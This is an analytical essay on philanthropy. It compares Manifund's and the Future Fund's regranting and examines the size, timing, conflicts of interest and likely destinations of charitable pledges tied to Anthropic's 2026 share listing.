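The 36% for Manifund is an upper limit, because some of the 54 grants it made in 2023 were initiated by regrantors without a public proposal.

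Manifund looks more successful than the Future Fund partly because its grants have had time to produce something. Three years passed between the first regrant to Timaeus and the merger, while the Future Fund's staff had to judge their regrants after 15 weeks. Some of the Future Fund's small AI grants may have done just as well without anyone checking.

Manifund and the Future Fund also differed greatly in staff time per dollar. Manifund handled about $1.4 million per full-time worker in 2023, while the Future Fund's team of five awarded about $26 million per person in four months. A programme can answer applicants quickly while its staff have plenty of time per dollar, so Manifund's experience is reassuring about fast decisions but not about the pace at which the Future Fund was spending.

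The field had also changed by 2025. Manifund could choose regrantors from AI safety organisations that barely existed in 2022, and some regrantors, including Hobbhahn, had worked on projects funded by earlier regrants. The same procedure may work better when more people know the field and have projects ready.

Because Manifund's proposals are public, an evaluator could follow up on the projects proposed for funding in 2023 and compare those that received money with those that did not. Outsiders cannot do this for the Future Fund. None of Manifund's three reviews makes this comparison, although it would show more about regranting than another list of Manifund's best grants.

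## Anthropic's listing and the donations now expected

Anthropic, its founders and its employees have promised shares worth more than $200 billion to charity and other public purposes. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED. As of early December, hardly any of the promised money has reached a charity, and nobody knows how much of it will go to AI safety.

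### Who has promised what

The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, a stake worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. The pledges are revocable, and their value changes quickly. In March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the same pledges at $37.8 billion, about a third of their value at the offering eight months later.

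Anthropic has also committed 5% of its shares, or nearly 850 million, to a new Public Benefit Fund. They are worth about $80 billion at $95 each, the price that UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* uses in its summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The fund could receive another 2% of the company, or about 340 million shares, if the share price passes $124.50, which is 50% above the offer price. At $124.50, those additional shares would be worth $42 billion.

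Despite its name, the fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, not an independent charity, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*. It may not pay for lobbying or political campaigns. When Anthropic announced the fund in October, stockholders still had to approve the plan. The company said the fund might make large gifts to traditional non-profits or pay particular groups of people directly, and the company has committed $200 million to studying how AI affects workers. None of this rules out funding AI safety, but most of the company's examples involved sharing the benefits of AI and softening its effects on jobs.

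The rest of the expected donations come from employees. About half of them take part in a programme that matches their gifts of equity, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Anthropic adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees, and one for each given by newer employees. Its listing filing shows that it reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimated that the employees' own pledges were worth about $23 billion.

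The two numbers are consistent if about 84% of the reserved shares match gifts at three to one. Those 462 million shares would match 154 million from employees, and the other 88 million would match another 88 million at one to one. Employees would then have pledged 242 million shares, worth $23 billion at $95 each. Based on the reserve alone, the pledges could be worth anywhere from about $17 billion (183 million shares), if every gift is matched at three to one, to $52 billion, if every gift is matched at one to one.

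The table values everything at both prices, because reports often mix them. It assumes that the employee figures leave out the founders' shares.

| Source | Shares | Value at $83 | Value at $95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 1,350 million | $112 billion | $128 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | 850 million | $71 billion | $81 billion |
| Company's match for employees | 550 million | $46 billion | $52 billion |
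| Employees' pledges | 242 million | $20 billion | $23 billion |
| Total, before rounding | 2,990 million | $248 billion | $284 billion |

The $156 billion in UA.News's headline therefore leaves out the founders. The total is almost 18% of the company, close to the "roughly 20%" of shares that Anthropic described in October as dedicated to the public good. Each $1 change in the share price changes the total by about $3 billion, so a $3 fall would reduce it by more than the $8 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014.

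### From a pledge to a payment

Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff*, an EA Forum post written a few months before the listing, predicted that the average employee would have to wait 180 days. That wait would end on 18 May if counted from the first day of trading.

Much of the money will probably go first to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that donors give to irrevocably and later recommend grants from. Employees have good tax reasons to use them, since someone who gives shares directly can claim a deduction and may avoid capital gains tax. A charity can end up with as much as 40% more as a result, according to experts cited in CNBC's *OpenAI employees say company has thwarted efforts to donate equity*. Anthropic already works with Daffy, a company that runs such accounts. At least until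 2025, OpenAI's employees needed the company's permission to transfer their equity and could not get it.

Money given to a donor-advised fund reaches the people doing the work only after the donor recommends a grant and the fund pays it. US law sets no deadline for that recommendation, so an employee could give $10 million in June 2027, and newspapers could count it as donated, while an AI safety group waits until 2030 for its share. Grantees learned in 2022 that an award did not guarantee payment, and donor-advised funds add another stage before a grant is even awarded.

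Institutions' announcements also need to be read carefully. *Live models and dashboards of anticipated AI wealth* (2026), a project that tracks such giving, reported in September that the OpenAI Foundation had committed $60 million over three years to AI forecasting for small farmers in Asia and East Africa. The project warns that such commitments can include credits and technical support, and notes that the announcement did not specify how much the foundation would pay out by the end of 2027.

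Past fortunes suggest that donors may be slow to give. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan, the founder of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy and need time to work out what to do. Adam Nash, the head of Daffy, expects AI workers to be quicker, though his business benefits if they are. Better evidence for his view is that about half of Anthropic's employees joined the matching programme before they could sell most of their shares. But the match gives them a reason to pledge early, and an early pledge doesn't show how soon they will recommend grants.

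### Compared with FTX's money

The clearest difference from 2022 is the source of the money. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). That revenue comes from customers paying for a product, whereas part of FTX's apparent wealth was its customers' deposits.

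Anthropic is still a young company, and its share price rests mainly on what investors expect. It had a net loss of $80.74 billion in the same half-year, about five times its revenue, though given the operating profit, the loss probably reflects accounting charges more than spending. Some people also object to how the company made its money. A court approved its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors in July, and other claims continue. A donor or charity might reasonably care about these disputes, but taking money made from Anthropic is different from accepting stolen deposits.

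Grantees should also have less to fear from clawbacks. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project and commented on the Future Fund in 2022, told Transformer that gifts of legitimately earned equity would not be clawed back even if the whole AI industry collapsed. He is probably right about employees' own shares, because they do not belong to Anthropic. The matching shares look fairly safe too, because issuing new shares to a charity dilutes a company's owners but gives away nothing that its creditors could have sold. Because Anthropic owns the Public Benefit Fund, a cash grant from it would be more like an FTX Foundation grant, and might be at risk if the company paid it while insolvent.

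The expected donations would also come from many more people than the Future Fund's money did. KSL puts Anthropic's workforce at 5,300, so about 2,650 employees are in the matching programme. A charity that loses one of these supporters can look for another, which was much harder when almost everything depended on Bankman-Fried. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told KSL that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, and he expects midsize donors to play an outsize role.

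Having many donors protects charities less than it might seem to, because most of the donors' wealth is in the same shares. Fifty Anthropic employees who support the same research group may disagree about its work, but a crash in the share price would make all of them poorer at once. Funding can fall sharply even when it comes from two separate fortunes, as FTX's failure and the fall in Meta's shares showed.

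Donor-advised funds can solve part of the problem. Once an employee has put shares into one, the fund can sell them without paying capital gains tax and buy safer assets, such as bonds. A research group promised three years of support would then depend on those assets instead of Anthropic's share price. The Future Fund's grantees had no such protection, because the money for unpaid awards stayed with the donor until FTX collapsed. But the protection works only if the fund sells the shares, and employees who believe in their company may not want it to.

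Charities also have a rough date to plan for this time, whereas the Future Fund gave its open-call applicants three weeks. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, told KSL that it had spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth. It found that it would need many more phones, which it supplies for about $15 each. This year it got investment to build a supply chain for them. AI safety groups cannot stockpile researchers, but they can prepare in other ways. *How not to fundraise* advises charities to hire general managers, finance staff and people who monitor the work, and to write a costed plan for growth. Jack, who wrote it and runs the advisory firm Ultra Philanthropy, says many donors want to support projects now that could absorb two or three times as much money next year.

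### Donors with a stake in what grantees find

The new money poses a conflict of interest that FTX's rarely did, because many AI safety organisations study Anthropic, whereas very few of the Future Fund's grantees studied cryptocurrency exchanges. These organisations test Anthropic's models, assess its safety claims and advise governments on how to regulate it. A donor with millions of dollars in Anthropic shares may sincerely want this work done well and still lose money if it leads to a slower release or a stricter law.

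A version of Anthropic's safety policy announced in February 2026 recommends that independent bodies review the major companies' safety claims, and requires that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's development, co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He acknowledged on LessWrong that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits best placed to do the reviews. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares but gets half its budget from the company's shareholders would still have to make cuts if the share price fell.

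Organisations have responded differently, as Transformer found in March.

| Organisation | Work | Rule on money from AI companies or their staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests what AI systems can do | None from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Epoch AI | Tracks AI progress | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | AI safety research and advocacy | No published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees |
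| Tarbell | AI journalism | None from frontier AI companies, and at present none from their employees |

METR added that it usually applies much stricter limits than its rule requires and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. As written, though, the rule seems to allow a gift from an Anthropic engineer who has no dealings with METR. Tarbell's rule is the simplest to apply, but it excludes people whose only connection may be an accounting job. Tarbell publishes Transformer, and Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the outlet that compared these policies has an interest in the question.

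These rules all depend on knowing who gave the money. Donors can give anonymously through donor-advised funds, and a pooled fund at Coefficient Giving or Longview may combine an Anthropic employee's gift with many others. METR would have to ask these intermediaries where their money came from and decide how large a share is too much.

A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* proposed several remedies. Organisations could publish the share of their income that comes from people with large AI holdings, or cap that share, and those doing especially sensitive work could refuse major gifts from such people. Donors could give sensitive groups several years of funding at once, or let someone independent decide on renewals. Other funders could pay for work that criticises AI companies.

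Paying in advance seems the most useful of these, because it reduces a grantee's worry about the next grant without reducing its budget. Disclosure is easy and would let readers judge for themselves. A cap is harder to sustain. A group with a $10 million budget and a 20% cap could take only $2 million from Anthropic donors and would need $8 million from elsewhere. That is possible while Coefficient Giving and others have money to spare, but the cap would limit the group's growth while the field around it was growing, and its leaders would be under pressure to raise the cap.

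The same commenter also worried that people might stop writing in favour of a pause in AI development to avoid annoying future donors. An adviser might also stop recommending pause campaigns to *any* client, because an Anthropic client who funds the adviser's other projects could think they were indirectly paying for the campaigns. Neither would break a conflict-of-interest rule, and outsiders would probably never find out.

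### Preparing before the money arrives

*The funding conversation we left unfinished* argued in late 2025 that EA should return to the questions about money it had dropped when FTX failed. Its main concern was how sudden wealth would change who joins the community and who leaves. One commenter thought this was unnecessary because the listing might not happen, and sensible billionaires would set up their own foundations or give directly to charities, as Moskovitz had, rather than hand money to "the EA community". If a large sum did arrive, the commenter argued, people could adapt then.

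Some of the behaviour people worried about began well before Anthropic listed. *How not to fundraise* reports that employees at leading AI companies were already receiving up to 20 unsolicited emails a week from charities and wealth managers, and thought people were scraping or guessing their addresses. When somebody in a WhatsApp group asked for suggestions to pass on to Anthropic employees, everyone proposed their own projects, including many that did not fit the request. This is one adviser's account, but it suggests that preparing only once the money arrived would have been too late.

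In May 2026, *Are we now in the vulture-feeding business?* blamed some of this on publicity. Influential people in EA were sharing an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, which predicted at least $37 billion a year in new giving from AI wealth. The post asked whether announcing the expected giving so loudly would attract the wrong people, and recalled CitizenTen's warning from 2022. It accepted that the news would get out eventually and that EA needed to attract talent.

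That concession is important because silence also has drawbacks. The Future Fund was most disappointed by how few founders from outside EA applied to its open call. Someone who might leave a good job to start a safety organisation needs to know, not just hear rumours, that money will be available. Anthropic's filing has now made the sums public. One commenter on the post objected to calling people "vultures" for rationally looking for funding, and recommended hiring enough grantmakers to examine their proposals properly, which seems more practical than trying to keep $200 billion quiet.

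*Incoming money, integrity and collective action problems*, by a staff member at the grantmaker Senterra Funders, explains why so many charities send emails that annoy everyone. A single email to an employee does little harm and might win a grant, so each charity has a reason to send one. If 300 charities each emailed the same 50 employees once, every employee would get 300 emails. The charities would need more fundraisers to compete, but would probably raise no more money in total.

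The author also worried about small dishonesties. Fundraisers may describe a chicken welfare project as climate work to a donor who cares about the climate, or ask for advice when they want a grant. Employees working 60 to 80 hours a week are less likely to notice this than full-time grantmakers.

Both posts recommend that donors rely on advisers and specialist funds. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* tells charities to become "legibly excellent", meaning that evaluators donors already trust should be able to see how good they are. A reader, Siobhan, objected that this tells newcomers to prove themselves to the existing gatekeepers, and noted that the advice came from somebody who runs an advisory firm. She had successfully raised money from strangers. The author admitted that his argument was "at best convenient" for him, but still thought cold emails to AI company employees did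 more harm than good.

They may both be right, since a careful letter to one suitable donor is very different from one of the many mass emails a donor gets each week. But Siobhan's objection is serious for AI safety, because a young researcher with no connections would have trouble getting a good rating from Coefficient Giving or Longview before doing the work that needs funding. The Future Fund's open call, despite its faults, let such a person apply.

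A commenter called Abraham made a related argument under the post on integrity. He thought the existing funds were few and held similar views, so sending most of the money through them would leave decisions to a few dozen people. He wrote that this would reduce grift but also experimentation. He preferred something like the Future Fund's regranting, which he called a "massive improvement in democratizing EA". A funder who had almost received one of those grants replied that he also wanted more experiments with regranting, but guessed that it had wasted a lot of money. Another commenter pointed out that most Anthropic employees lack the time and expertise to set up such a programme.

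The last point need not be decisive, because employees do not have to run a regranting programme themselves. Manifund already runs one, and a donor-advised fund can make a grant to it as easily as to a larger institution. Manifund lacks money, which the employees will have.

### Spending quickly or saving

The usual argument for spending quickly is that AI is advancing fast. If AI systems could become dangerous within a few years, research funded in 2035 may come too late. Soskis told KSL that AI wealth carries a sense of "extreme peril" as well as promise, and that this should make donors act with more urgency than earlier philanthropists.

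Donors outside the AI companies have another reason to give early. Kaufman argued in December 2025 that donors do more good by giving now if their favourite charities will receive much more money next year. If an organisation will raise $2 million this year and $20 million next year, a gift of $200,000 adds 10% to its budget this year but only 1% next year. The earlier gift could also pay for the managers and systems the organisation needs to grow. The argument is strongest for organisations that could use much larger sums later. If the expected money never comes, an organisation may have hired people it can't keep, as happened to some of the Future Fund's grantees.

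Others would save part of the money. A commenter on *The funding conversation* thought that Phil Trammell, who argues for patient giving, had been right before FTX failed, and that things might have gone quite differently if people had put much of that money aside. But as another commenter noted, the estate could recover unspent FTX money more easily, so a charity that had saved its grant might have had to hand it over. Saving makes much more sense with honestly earned money, particularly once a donor-advised fund has sold the shares.

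The rest of that discussion was about global poverty over a century. One participant calculated that $1 million would grow to $868 million in 100 years at 7% a year. If saving a life costs $3,500 now and about $9 million in 2126, when the world is much richer, the donor could save 285 lives now or 96 then. The person replying imagined a country that would stay poor for 200 years without help. If $1 million has a 1% chance of starting the country's growth now, and the larger sum has a 4% chance in a century, giving now produces an expected two good years (1% of 200) and waiting produces four (4% of 100). They disagreed mostly about how long poverty will last, which neither could measure.

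The relevant period is much shorter for AI safety donors. At the same 7%, money grows by about 40% in five years, so saving is better only if a dollar then does at least 71% as much good as a dollar does now. It might do much less if the important decisions about AI have already been made or other donors have funded all the best projects. It might do more if, for instance, AI systems can by then carry out safety research and money can buy the computing power to run them. Nobody knows which is more likely, and this uncertainty seems to justify saving some of the money, but not most of it. Donors who save by keeping Anthropic shares are also betting on one company.

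One objection to saving is more about honesty than returns. A commenter wrote that they would be furious if a charity they supported quietly invested their gift instead of using it. A charity should tell donors if it plans to do this, but keeping a year's costs in reserve is different, and some grantees badly needed such a reserve in 2022.

### How much will reach AI safety

TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the employees' money will go to AI safety research and to organisations connected with EA. The two overlap, but EA also supports many causes unrelated to AI. Woo reports in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that animal charities are preparing for the money too. GiveWell, which mostly recommends global health charities, may receive a lot of it, and donors could also give to a university or a local hospital. The gifts made public so far are not for AI safety.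 Anthropic gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco, and the US Treasury Secretary has announced that at least one co-founder will give to a savings programme for American children.

Employees' pledges and the company's match come to about $75 billion at $95 a share. If, for illustration, a tenth of that went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive $750 million a year, compared with the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. A share of 1% would bring in $75 million a year, which a few existing organisations could probably absorb.

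It is also unclear what kind of safety work donors will choose. Transformer expects groups that evaluate models, do alignment research or design practical rules for AI companies to do well, while PauseAI, Evitable and MIRI, which are far more critical of building advanced AI, will probably receive little. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. Donors might also decline to fund advocacy for a pause because they think a pause is a bad idea, as many people without shares do, and their reasons would not be clear from their grants alone.

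Some evidence suggests that the money can support limits on AI companies. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation, and by March its employees had given $401,250 to four such candidates. But most of the promised shares cannot fund election campaigns, because the Public Benefit Fund's rules and US law on donor-advised funds forbid it. Employees who want to fund campaigns will have to use their own taxed income, without a match, so the tax and matching rules favour research over politics even if the donors do not. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of EA, told Transformer he would be very enthusiastic if employees used their wealth to improve their own industry, because they know it well. He also thought companies would struggle to resist competitive pressure without industry-wide accountability.

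Coefficient Giving is the most obvious place to give for employees who do not want to choose grants themselves. It offers funds for particular causes to donors who give more than $250,000 a year. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that it "might grow a lot", partly because it wants to spend faster, but that he did not expect it to become overwhelmingly dominant. In October 2025 it had acknowledged that it provided a large share of AI safety funding and asked other funders to correct its blind spots. New donors who join its funds would give it more money but do little to correct those blind spots.

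Experienced grantmakers may be harder to find than money. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, told KSL that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". In late 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had three grant investigators for more than $140 million of grants that year, or about $47 million each. At that rate, the $750 million a year in the example above would need 16 investigators. That is a small number for gifts of this size, but most people who could do the job well already work for an AI safety organisation, often one that hopes to receive the money.
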